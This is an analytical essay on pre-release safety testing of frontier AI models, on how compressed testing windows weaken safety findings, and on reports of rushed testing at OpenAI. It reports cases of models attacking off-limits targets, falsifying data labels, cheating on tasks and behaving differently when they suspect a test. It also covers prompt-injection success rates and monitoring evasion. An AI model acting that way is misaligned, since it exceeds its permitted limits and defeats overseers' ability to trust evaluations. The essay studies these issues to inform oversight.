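# Release deadlines and short testing windows: how far to discount a finding that an AI model is safe

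## How AI models are tested before release

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and publish some of the results. They aim to catch serious dangers while they can still fix the model, restrict who may use it or hold it back. For example, a model might give real help to someone building a biological weapon, or be ready to break into computer systems that nobody asked it to touch. Testing usually ends in a safety finding, a conclusion by the developer or an outside tester that the model is safe enough in a stated respect. In 2024 and 2025, staff and outside testers told reporters that developers had squeezed some of these tests into days to meet launch dates.

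A case from September 2026 shows why this is difficult for readers. Developers now usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what they concluded. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as "Critical", the higher of its two danger levels, for biological and chemical weapons. One of the external evaluators (people or bodies outside the developer that test a model) was SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. It had agreed with OpenAI on five business days of testing but, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, received four and reduced the scope of its assessment. In its disclosure, SecureBio noted that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days under AEF-1, a standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted.

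The short testing window is a reason to be less confident in the conclusion, but not to reject it. OpenAI also ran its own tests, and four days of expert work provide some evidence, though less than a month would. The discount is how far confidence should fall below what an unhurried test would justify. Estimating it requires knowing what the tests are meant to show and what testers would have done with the missing days.

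### Three kinds of safety finding

Capability tests measure what a model can do when testers try hard to make it do dangerous work. Developers tie these tests to risk thresholds, the levels of ability at which their own rules require stronger protections. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which Astra did reach, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. No test can directly check whether a model meets a definition like that, least of all in biology, so testers build stand-ins. In one biology test, OpenAI gave Astra part of an unpublished set of laboratory measurements on three bat coronaviruses and had it predict the rest, which recorded how well each virus entered cells through the receptor proteins of various mammals. After surveying 14 outside experts, OpenAI chose 0.75 as the score that would indicate danger,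 though it admits the choice was difficult. Astra scored 0.42, and a version without refusal training scored 0.45. Astra also fell short on the other three stand-ins for the Critical level.

On this evidence, OpenAI can claim only that its testers did not see the ability when they tried these four tasks, not that the model lacks it. OpenAI calls its results a "lower bound" because other prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out more ability. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) adds that no evaluation of this type directly measures biological risk.

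Alignment tests examine what a model tends to do when it has a choice. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises and planted a second, easier target in the surrounding test equipment, which was off limits to the model. The company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, mounted a substantial attack on the planted target 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. Such a result measures how often a model misbehaves in a particular set of situations. It shows that the model is well behaved only if real use resembles those situations and the good behaviour did not come from recognising a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI concedes that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. In a broader simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra drew roughly half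 as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Testers of safeguards assume that the model could do harm and check whether its refusal training, the filters on questions and answers, and the monitoring of use would prevent it. Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attacks on AI systems, tried 1,810 attacks on Astra that used hidden instructions in outside material to try to make the model take harmful actions. With 15 tries at each scenario, the attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for Sol. Such a result always depends on the attackers' skill and patience. Testers who have not tried hard to break the safeguards can report little about how well they work. After its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, SecureBio stated that it had not systematically assessed resistance to jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's refusals) and was therefore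 uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get past the safeguards.

"Tested and found safe" can mean that testers did not see a dangerous ability, did not see a harmful tendency, or did not get past a safeguard. Evidence for one of these is poor evidence for the others. For example, a model that refuses every dangerous question may still be able to answer it.

### The stages of an evaluation

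Testing begins when the developer gives the tester access to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model that may differ from the one customers get. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio had access to two checkpoints from April 2 to April 9, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. For the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to several, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for the one that OpenAI described as the representative launch candidate. The testing window runs from first access until findings can no longer affect the release decision.

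Evaluators then set up the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, advises them to define what they want to measure before they choose tasks, prompts and scoring rules. Much of the skill is in elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. The evaluator repeatedly changes a prompt or a setting and checks the effect. The guide recommends making these adjustments using only part of the test items, typically 70–80%, and holding back the rest for the final score.

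One of SecureBio's tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much test results depend on elicitation. The task was to design genetic sequences that evade the screening used by companies that sell DNA. The launch candidate refused outright. A variant without refusal training found a method that evaded a commercial screening program on the large majority of attempts, though the method was already known and inconvenient in practice. An evaluator with access only to the launch candidate would have seen the refusal but not learned that the model had this ability.

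Running the tests takes a long time. Evaluators start with small trial runs to check the set-up, then repeat each task several times because a model's answers vary. A single attempt can last more than a day. In a test that OpenAI's own experts supervised, Astra needed 29 hours to break into a web browser. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to break into the public version. The time people can spend also limits testing. Three SecureBio biologists spent about 22 hours between them questioning the GPT-5.5 checkpoints.

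While the runs are under way, somebody also has to check for broken tests. When OpenAI's staff read transcripts, they discovered that some interim checkpoints had worked out a fact about a protein test that the model was not supposed to know, because a label in the test environment contained the phrase "single_true". That fault could make a model look more able than it is. Other faults can make it look less able, as when a provider serves the model with faulty settings or the model misreads the instructions. Some errors remain after launch. OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of health advice, on September 22, nineteen days after release, because it had misconfigured the original runs.

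Analysts turn test scores into a judgement, and this step leaves more room for interpretation than the precise scores suggest. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory know-how, Astra scored 63%, well below the expert mark of 80%. But it had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI used the higher figure, which was the cautious choice. An analyst who hadn't looked into the refusals would have recorded that Astra comfortably passed the safety test.

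The final steps are the report and the decision on release. The developer summarises the results in its system card, and some external evaluators publish their own reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what developers should disclose in such reports, including how the results informed decisions, though evaluators who spoke to NPR still described transparency as poor. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. A bad result doesn't always prevent release, because the developer can fix the model or its safeguards and test again if there is time.

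### What a short window removes

Testing can't produce a finding unless at least part of each stage is done. The rest of each stage can be cut back, and a reader of the final report may never notice.

| Stage | The least that must happen | What tends to go first |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A connection to one checkpoint | Later checkpoints; versions without refusal training |
| Set-up | A choice of tasks and scoring rules | New tests; most of the elicitation |
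| Running | One pass through some tasks | Repeats; tasks that last many hours |
| Checking | Confirmation that the runs finished | Transcript reading; re-runs of failed tests |
| Analysis | A comparison of scores with a threshold | Expert review of odd or borderline results |
| Report | A stated conclusion | Details of method and limits |
| Decision | A yes or a no | The round of fixes and fresh tests |

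*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) supports the middle rows. According to the paper, evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt existing ones, build custom tools around the model or re-run failed tests, and can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities. The paper bases this on published evaluation reports, earlier literature and conversations with experts, not on an experiment. The Astra card describes one such case, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined whether Astra could evade monitoring. The institute did not complete the tests in which the model acts over many steps, and it noted that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

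An entire test can also take place after the decision it was meant to inform. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's biology safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited set of organisations. Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best performers refuse over 90%. SecureBio does not say why the test came after the release. The result was too late to inform that limited release, though it could still matter for a wider one.

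When testing time is short, most of the work dropped first would have revealed more ability or misbehaviour, so a rushed test is biased towards finding no danger. The size of that bias depends on how likely the test was to catch a serious flaw if one existed. Rushing can also leave false alarms uncorrected, such as one produced by a leaked answer like "single_true", and Charnock and colleagues expect extra time to remove these too. A short test can still be informative when it finds something. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that evaluations "over the past few days", together with expert assessments, had left it unable to rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A few days were enough to raise that concern, but they would have been much weaker grounds for concluding that there was nothing to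 worry about.

Longer testing windows can delay a release and take up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues point out that the model may also change so much over 20 business days that the evaluators' checkpoint no longer matches the product.

### Four reasons for doubt

A reader may doubt a safety finding because the testers had too little time, they were working to a fixed deadline, someone had a financial interest in the result, or someone lied. Public debate tends to treat these as one problem, although they need different evidence and remedies.

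Testers who have too little time never reach the work that would have exposed the flaw, however honest they are, and more days would help. A fixed date causes a different problem, schedule pressure, which is the influence of a set or expected release date on what people test, how they read the results and what they decide. Schedule pressure can affect even a team that has had plenty of time. After two months of testing, the team may still get an ambiguous result just before the launch and have to choose between working for another week and calling the result a pass.

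Financial interest depends on who gains from a favourable answer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to maintain good relations with AI companies. SecureBio accepts company funding for some assessments, but never on terms that depend on the results. Dishonesty, by contrast, means knowing of a danger and reporting that there is none. Showing it requires evidence of what the person knew, which the length of a test does not provide.

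Too little time and a fixed release date can limit testing even when nobody is dishonest. SecureBio chooses its own methods, controls its write-up and discloses how long it had with a model, yet it had only four business days with Astra. Money may well explain why the window was so short. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators work in a rush because the companies "have all the bargaining power". But the tests SecureBio dropped would still be missing if a scheduling mistake had caused the short window.

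## What staff and testers said about rushed testing in 2024 and 2025

Two newspaper reports about OpenAI brought rushed testing to public attention. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 on the tests of GPT-4o, and the Financial Times reported in April 2025 on the tests of later models. Most of the reporters' sources were anonymous. OpenAI denied being careless but conceded some of the facts, and those concessions are better evidence than the complaints.

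### GPT-4o in the spring of 2024

In late 2023, OpenAI announced a "preparedness" team to test its models for catastrophic risks, which it defined as incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply the team's procedure. According to the Post's article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, OpenAI's leaders set a launch date in May 2024, and the company invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the tests to meet that date. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." Testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees.

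OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged the launch had been stressful for staff. A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said the week had been long enough to complete the tests, but the timing had been "squeezed" and this was "just not the best way to do it".

He also described the team's preparations. In April he warned the company's leaders, including its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that time would be tight. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so it could start as soon as the final model arrived. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the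 Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

A week of testing is more useful when the evaluators are already trained and the tests rehearsed. But the representative claimed only that the team finished the tests it had planned, which doesn't show that those tests would have caught a serious flaw, or that anyone had time to follow up an odd result. The fallback plan protected the launch date as well as the public, because OpenAI could have released the older model on the same day if the final one had failed.

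Many of the employees who objected expected GPT-4o to pass, and the results that OpenAI later published help to explain why. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model had ten attempts at each of 172 hacking exercises and solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. In 100 trials, it never completed all the steps needed to copy itself and run independently. These employees were dismayed that OpenAI had treated its new procedure as an afterthought, but they were not claiming that GPT-4o was dangerous.

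### Which of the GPT-4o tests OpenAI compressed

The system card seems at first to contradict the Post. In it, OpenAI describes nearly four months of red-teaming, from early March to late June 2024, in which more than 100 outsiders probed the model for harmful behaviour.

The two accounts describe different work. OpenAI asked the red-teamers to explore what the model could do and test its protections, paying particular attention to the risks of spoken input and output. Ten people began with an early checkpoint that could handle only one exchange at a time. Groups of 30 and then 65 people tested more developed versions, and in the last phase 65 people tried near-final versions through the voice feature of the iPhone app. The week that the Post described was for the preparedness tests, which covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its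 own.

OpenAI says in the card that it ran preparedness tests throughout training and made "a final sweep" before launch, but it gives no dates for the sweep. The sweep was most likely the compressed week, since the representative told the Post that the team had already tested an earlier version and was waiting for the final one.

| Work on GPT-4o | When it took place | Effect of the May launch date |
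|---|---|---|
| Preparedness tests on earlier versions | During training and development | None reported |
| Preparedness tests on the final model | One week before launch | Compressed |
| Safety Advisory Group's analysis | Between those tests and launch | Compressed |
| Outside red-teaming | Early March to late June | Not compressed, but the last weeks came after the text launch |
| Tests by METR and Apollo Research | After the text launch | Too late to affect that launch |

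OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13 with text output only, so about six weeks of the red-teaming came too late to influence that decision, but in time for the voice feature, which OpenAI held back. By July, the company planned to release voice in the autumn because safety tests were still under way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. At least one preparedness test must have taken longer than a week, because researchers measured how persuasive the voice was by surveying more than 3,800 people and questioning them again a week later.

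The launch date therefore shortened only part of OpenAI's safety work on GPT-4o: the last check for catastrophic risks on the version customers were about to get, and the advisory group's time to consider the results. The company was willing to delay a feature for safety testing, but it released the text model on the planned date.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

After the GPT-4o launch, Held told the Post that OpenAI had committed to allocating more time. Nine months after the Post published her reply, the Financial Times reported that testing time had shrunk further. It cited eight people, whom Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) describes as OpenAI staff or outside testers. They said they had "just days" to evaluate new models, including the soon-to-be-released o3. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, which came out in 2023. One person said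 testers had found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*.

The contrast between six months and a few days compares the longest known testing period with some of the shortest. GPT-4 was also less familiar to its testers than o3, which arrived after two years of work on similar models. The figures show that testers had much less time than before, but not how much less testing they did.

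The Financial Times also reported two complaints about how OpenAI used the time. One concerned tests in which a model is trained further on specialised material, such as biology data, to see how much it could help a determined group. OpenAI had committed to such tests. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the newspaper found that the company had run them only on older, less capable models, so nobody outside the company could tell how newer ones such as o1 and o3-mini would perform.

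Readers can check this complaint more easily than a claim that testing was rushed, because OpenAI publishes descriptions of its tests. In its safety report for o3-mini, the company mentioned that GPT-4o could solve a biology task after extra training, but it gave no such result for any newer model. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* made the broader claim that some researchers thought OpenAI was no longer testing rigorously for risks such as biological weapons. The o3-mini report supports only the narrower complaint, because OpenAI could still have been testing the newer models for biological risks without giving them the extra training.

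The other complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then kept working on the model. A former member of its technical staff called this bad practice. Later training could add an ability or weaken a safeguard after the testers have finished. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That would resolve the complaint if it were true of every release, but to check this, an outsider would need to know what had changed between the two versions, and by how much.

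Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI attributed the faster pace partly to automated testing, so a day of testing may have covered more in 2025 than in 2023. It said that there was no standard requirement for the extra training, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did. In the replies that The Decoder lists, OpenAI did not dispute that testers had less time, but argued that they needed less.

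### What the lawsuits allege

Matthew and Maria Raine and other families allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing. The Raines sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April 2025. They say that ChatGPT guided him to that decision. Their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* includes claims of defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

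In complaints from November 2025, lawyers for other families allege that Altman learned that Google would present its Gemini model on May 14, 2024, and ordered OpenAI to launch GPT-4o a day earlier, according to International Business Times UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. They say OpenAI then compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. Florida, which sued in June 2026, makes a similar claim and adds that safety staff demanded more time and that Altman personally overruled them, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

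No court has found these allegations to be true. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve lawsuits over ChatGPT (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026), including the Raine case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The litigation was still at an early stage in August, when the judge now in charge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). OpenAI has denied responsibility for Adam's death in its court filings (CBS News, *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*).

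Parts of the allegation go well beyond what the Post's sources said. The sources described pressure to meet a date that the company's leaders had set, but did not mention an order from Altman to beat Google or a refusal by him to give the testers more time. The preparedness representative even said his team had the full support of top executives. He had reason to defend them, so his statement doesn't disprove the allegation, but proving it would take emails or sworn testimony. The claim about months of testing is also too broad if it covers all of OpenAI's safety work, because outside red-teaming had begun in early March.

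The compressed week alone does not link OpenAI's testing to Adam's death. None of the four preparedness categories covered how the model talks to a person in distress. Outside red-teamers did explore self-harm, but OpenAI did not squeeze their work into that week. A court could find that OpenAI tested GPT-4o badly for this danger, but the rush the Post described would not establish it.

### Late safety reports

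Some criticism of AI companies in this period was about publishing safety reports late, which is a different failing from testing too quickly. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 weeks before it published a safety report, so early users had no account of the tests. But the timing of a report does not show how long a company tested, since a company can test for months and still be slow to write up the results.

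OpenAI both compressed the final preparedness tests for GPT-4o and published the system card late, on August 8, twelve weeks after the launch. When the Post's article came out in July, readers could not yet compare Held's assurance with a full description of the tests. The late card makes the safety finding harder to judge, but it is no reason to think the tests themselves were worse.

### How far to trust the testimony

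Several articles about rushed testing rely on the same witnesses. City AM, The Decoder and Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, all repeated the Financial Times' findings. Florida's complaint quotes what the preparedness representative told the Post, so it isn't separate confirmation. All the coverage relies on the Post's three critical sources and the Financial Times' eight, which is at most eleven people because some may have spoken to both newspapers.

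Anonymity makes these people harder to assess, because a reader can't tell whether they ran the tests or heard about them from a colleague, or whether they had fallen out with the company. But the Post's sources had a plausible reason to stay anonymous. They feared retaliation, and in June 2024 several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release staff from confidentiality agreements so that they could warn the public about risks.

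Some critics gave their names, but they were less close to the events. William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates, but he had resigned in February 2024, before the GPT-4o tests. Jan Leike, who co-led a different safety team, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was describing the company's priorities and did not mention the week of testing. Daniel Kokotajlo complained in the Financial Times' report that companies were in a rush and had no legal duty to disclose what their models could do, but he had left OpenAI about a year before the o3 tests. These statements make the anonymous accounts more believable but can't confirm the details.

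The fact that people felt rushed deserves little weight alone, because staff may complain before any deadline and newspapers hear more from unhappy testers than from contented ones. Suppose, for illustration, that somebody complains before 90% of rushed launches and 60% of unhurried ones. A reader who thought a launch equally likely to be either should raise the probability that it was rushed only from 50% to 60% after hearing of a complaint.

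The objection is much weaker against specific facts that the company accepted. OpenAI's representative confirmed that the final GPT-4o tests took one week, called the timing squeezed and said that the advisory group had limited time. He was defending the process and had no reason to invent these details, so a reader can treat the compressed week as established. He also told the Post that the team had said afterwards, "Let's not do it again", which is hard to dismiss as ordinary grumbling. The party invitations rest on the Post's reporting. They show that OpenAI expected to launch, but not that it would have ignored a bad result. The representative and his colleagues disagreed about whether a week was enough, which is a matter of judgement.

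The evidence for the 2025 account is weaker in some respects. "Just days" could mean two days or nine, and it may not have applied to every team. But more people spoke, and OpenAI's answers fit their claim that testing had become much shorter. OpenAI's own o3-mini report supports the claim that it made limited use of specially trained models. The claim that OpenAI tested checkpoints is also solid, since the company defended the practice, but outsiders could not verify how close the checkpoints were to the released models.

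None of these insiders gave a first-hand account of rushed testing at Google, Meta, xAI or Anthropic. The Financial Times described Google, Meta and xAI as rivals that OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with. The Post quoted Andrew Strait, a former ethics and policy researcher at Google DeepMind, but he was warning about companies that set their own safety standards and did not describe a test at Google. The testimony gives no basis for ranking OpenAI below its competitors. Staff at those competitors may have had more time, or they may have had the same complaints and kept them private. The access dates that evaluators publish are a better basis for comparison, because they don't depend on who was willing to talk to a reporter.

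## How many days outside evaluators were given

Since September 2024, outside evaluators have had between three days and about three weeks to test an unreleased model, according to published figures. Most of these figures come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by Michael Chen (miclchen), who collected them from system cards and evaluators' reports. He used an AI model for the research, spot-checked and corrected its work, and advises readers who need verified information to consult the original sources.

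In the table below, the row for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes from METR's report. The rows for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's system card, except for SecureBio's four days, which NPR reported. The other windows are second-hand, from Chen's quotations of the originals. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, and Irregular is a security company that tests models' hacking ability.

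| Model and release | Evaluator | Published time | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Testing ended three days before launch |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | METR tested an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | "Most" of the work fell in that week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | OpenAI and METR give different figures |
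| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | First access came four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute; Apollo Research | Under a week each | Anthropic called it "fairly short notice" |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Main results date from after a bug warning on day nine |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Testing began 11 days before launch |
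| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | At least two or three days were for red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute; CAISI | 3 working days; one week | Shortest time listed for a government body |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Not stated | Apollo gave no formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | No systematic test of resistance to jailbreaks |
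| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | Apollo says low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days | SecureBio reduced the scope |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | Tests of monitoring over many steps unfinished |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Irregular | Not stated | OpenAI's card mentions no time limit |

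### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

A published testing window can be much longer than the time an evaluator spends on the final model. According to the dated log in METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR received an early checkpoint on November 4, 2025 and another on November 7. On November 11, OpenAI told METR to treat the second checkpoint as final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR collected its main results after this warning, so it had at most one week of the two-week window to do so. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14, two days after the warning.

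METR still made several of the checks that hurried testers tend to skip. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate for this model was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% range from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. An automated monitor searched 385 test runs for cheating and flagged 27. METR's staff read those runs, confirmed 14 cases and counted them as failures, which lowered the estimate by about an hour. METR had to collect its main results later, but the days spent on the early checkpoint let staff review tasks it had failed and find seven that were faulty. Leaving those out would have raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes.

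METR also did not complete a like-for-like comparison between its own software for running the model and OpenAI's, partly because of problems with its infrastructure. It found no signs of deliberate underperformance in the model's visible reasoning in 81 transcripts, but described this evidence as weak. It relied on OpenAI's answers about how the company had trained the model, without verifying them. Extra days would have let METR read more transcripts, but checking OpenAI's answers would have required access to the company's records or staff.

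METR could tolerate these gaps because its result was far below the level it considered dangerous. It was assessing whether OpenAI's models might soon speed up AI research more than tenfold or survive on their own outside human control. Even its pessimistic projection for the next six months stayed below a time horizon of 20 hours, which METR considered too low for either danger. If the estimate had been close to the dangerous level, an error of an hour or two could have changed the conclusion.

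### Three days with GPT-6 Astra

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. On two of those days, it could run large numbers of tests and read the model's reasoning, according to OpenAI's card. In one exercise, Astra worked as a researcher on the welfare of AI models and could falsify data labels. It did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another 20,000 runs, Astra was told in its instructions that inaccurate data would harm welfare, and it falsified nothing.

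On these figures, Astra falsified data about 200 times less often than its predecessor. But Apollo warned that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. It cited the limited testing window and the model's frequent remarks that it was being tested. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra made such remarks in 50.6% of samples. At the setting below, it did so in 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5.

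Three days was enough for Apollo to run a single exercise 30,000 times, but more runs of it could not show whether Astra would behave equally well when it did not suspect a test. To find out, testers would have to build more convincing situations or find another way to tell whether Astra behaved well only because it thought it was being tested. Either would take longer than repeating the exercise.

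The UK AI Security Institute had the same difficulty, although it did find misbehaviour. It gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its behaviour. The institute was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card. Their results could make the finding more or less worrying, but would come too late for the initial release decision.

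### Apollo's decision on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday, January 24, 2026, and a second on Monday, January 26. Anthropic released the model on Thursday, February 5. According to the system card, which Chen quotes, Apollo decided not to provide any formal assessment "at this stage" because it expected the experiments it needed to take "a significant amount of time" to develop.

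The card does not state how long Apollo had. The launch came twelve days after the first checkpoint, but Chen notes that Apollo has indicated its testing window was shorter. Two government bodies tested the model before the same launch, the UK institute in three working days and CAISI in a one-week window. Their work doesn't show that Apollo could have finished its testing that quickly, because Apollo believed it had to develop new experiments, while an evaluator with suitable tests ready can start running them immediately.

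Apollo's decision should barely change a reader's view of Opus 4.6's alignment. A clean result gives some reason to think a danger is absent because it comes from a test that could have found the danger, and Apollo never completed such a test. The decision is easy to mistake for a clean result because the evaluator reports no danger in either case.

Apollo raised no alarm after some days with the model. This is some evidence of safety, because even brief contact with a model can expose a glaring problem, but it only counts against problems obvious enough to appear before Apollo had built the experiments it thought necessary. Deception and sabotage, which Apollo specialises in, are unlikely to be that obvious, since a model that deceives well will look honest in a casual test.

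The reason given for Apollo's refusal was the time needed to develop experiments. This is a criticism of the testing schedule and would apply equally to a safe model. The opposite reading, that Apollo refused because it suspected the model was dangerous, therefore has no support either.

A count of evaluators can hide this distinction. Three outside bodies had access to Opus 4.6 before its release, but only two of them could have contributed a safety finding. Anthropic's card disclosed Apollo's decision, so readers could correct the count. If Apollo had run its existing tests and published a low rate of misbehaviour, the card would have looked more reassuring, even though Apollo did not think it had the experiments to support a judgement. With Astra, Apollo published its rates with a warning. That gave readers more information than they had about Opus 4.6, but the rates are easy to quote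 without the warning.

### Counting the days

The published figures don't all count the same thing. Chen cautions that an evaluator who received access seven days before a launch did not necessarily have seven days to test. The figures also mix calendar days with working days. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 and the UK institute's eight days with Opus 4.5 both started on a Thursday and contained six weekdays, though one of SecureBio's was Good Friday. The UK institute's time therefore fell from six working days with Opus 4.5 to three with Opus 4.6, a smaller drop than the change from "8" to "3" suggests.

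OpenAI's system card lists 15 days for METR's evaluation of o3 and o4-mini, while METR's report lists three weeks. One figure may include preparation or writing time that the other leaves out. The six-day gap is as long as METR's entire window for o1-preview, so a difference of a few days between two models may come from different ways of counting.

METR's window for GPT-5 is the longest in the table for a single evaluator. METR received its first checkpoint on July 10, 2025 and shared preliminary results on August 1, 17 weekdays in all. That is close to AEF-1's 20 business days, and most of the other windows are less than half as long. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, which left it a few days to act on the results. For o1-preview, METR finished on September 9, 2024, and OpenAI launched the model three days later.

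Better access also lets evaluators learn more each day. METR (2026) reports that for GPT-5.6 Sol it received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, although its main measurement depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. For GPT-4.5, it had only an earlier checkpoint. An evaluator could learn more from a week with the final model and its reasoning than from two weeks with a version the developer is about to replace.

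### Why the figures don't establish a trend

Comparing each evaluator's time across models removes some of these differences. METR's time rose from six days with o1-preview to three weeks with GPT-5, then fell to two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK institute had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, six weekdays with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. SecureBio went from six weekdays with GPT-5.5 to four business days with Astra. Apollo had under a week with Sonnet 4.5 and three days with Astra.

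METR, the UK institute and SecureBio each had a shorter window for their most recent evaluation than for the one before, and Apollo's earlier window could have been at least as long as its latest. That would be worrying if it continued, but each evaluator has only a few data points, and some models needed more new testing than others. For example, METR treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a small step beyond GPT-5, so it had less to find out. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues noted that some recent evaluations had run for longer, but that evaluators in general still got "days rather than weeks".

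Missing figures are a bigger problem. Chen included only models with a stated or approximate testing time, and he warns that many others had outside tests of undisclosed length. OpenAI's card for Astra gives the number of days only for Apollo, and readers know SecureBio's window only because SecureBio disclosed it. Developers may prefer to publish generous windows, in which case the typical window is shorter than the table suggests. Or evaluators may be more likely to mention the time when it was too short, which would make the typical window longer than the table suggests. Nobody outside the companies can tell which effect is larger.

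Almost all the figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind appears once in Chen's list, for Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, when outside testers had access for "a number of weeks". Meta and xAI are not on the list, although METR says xAI has given it access to models. The figures don't cover testing by the developers' own staff, who may have had much longer than any outsider.

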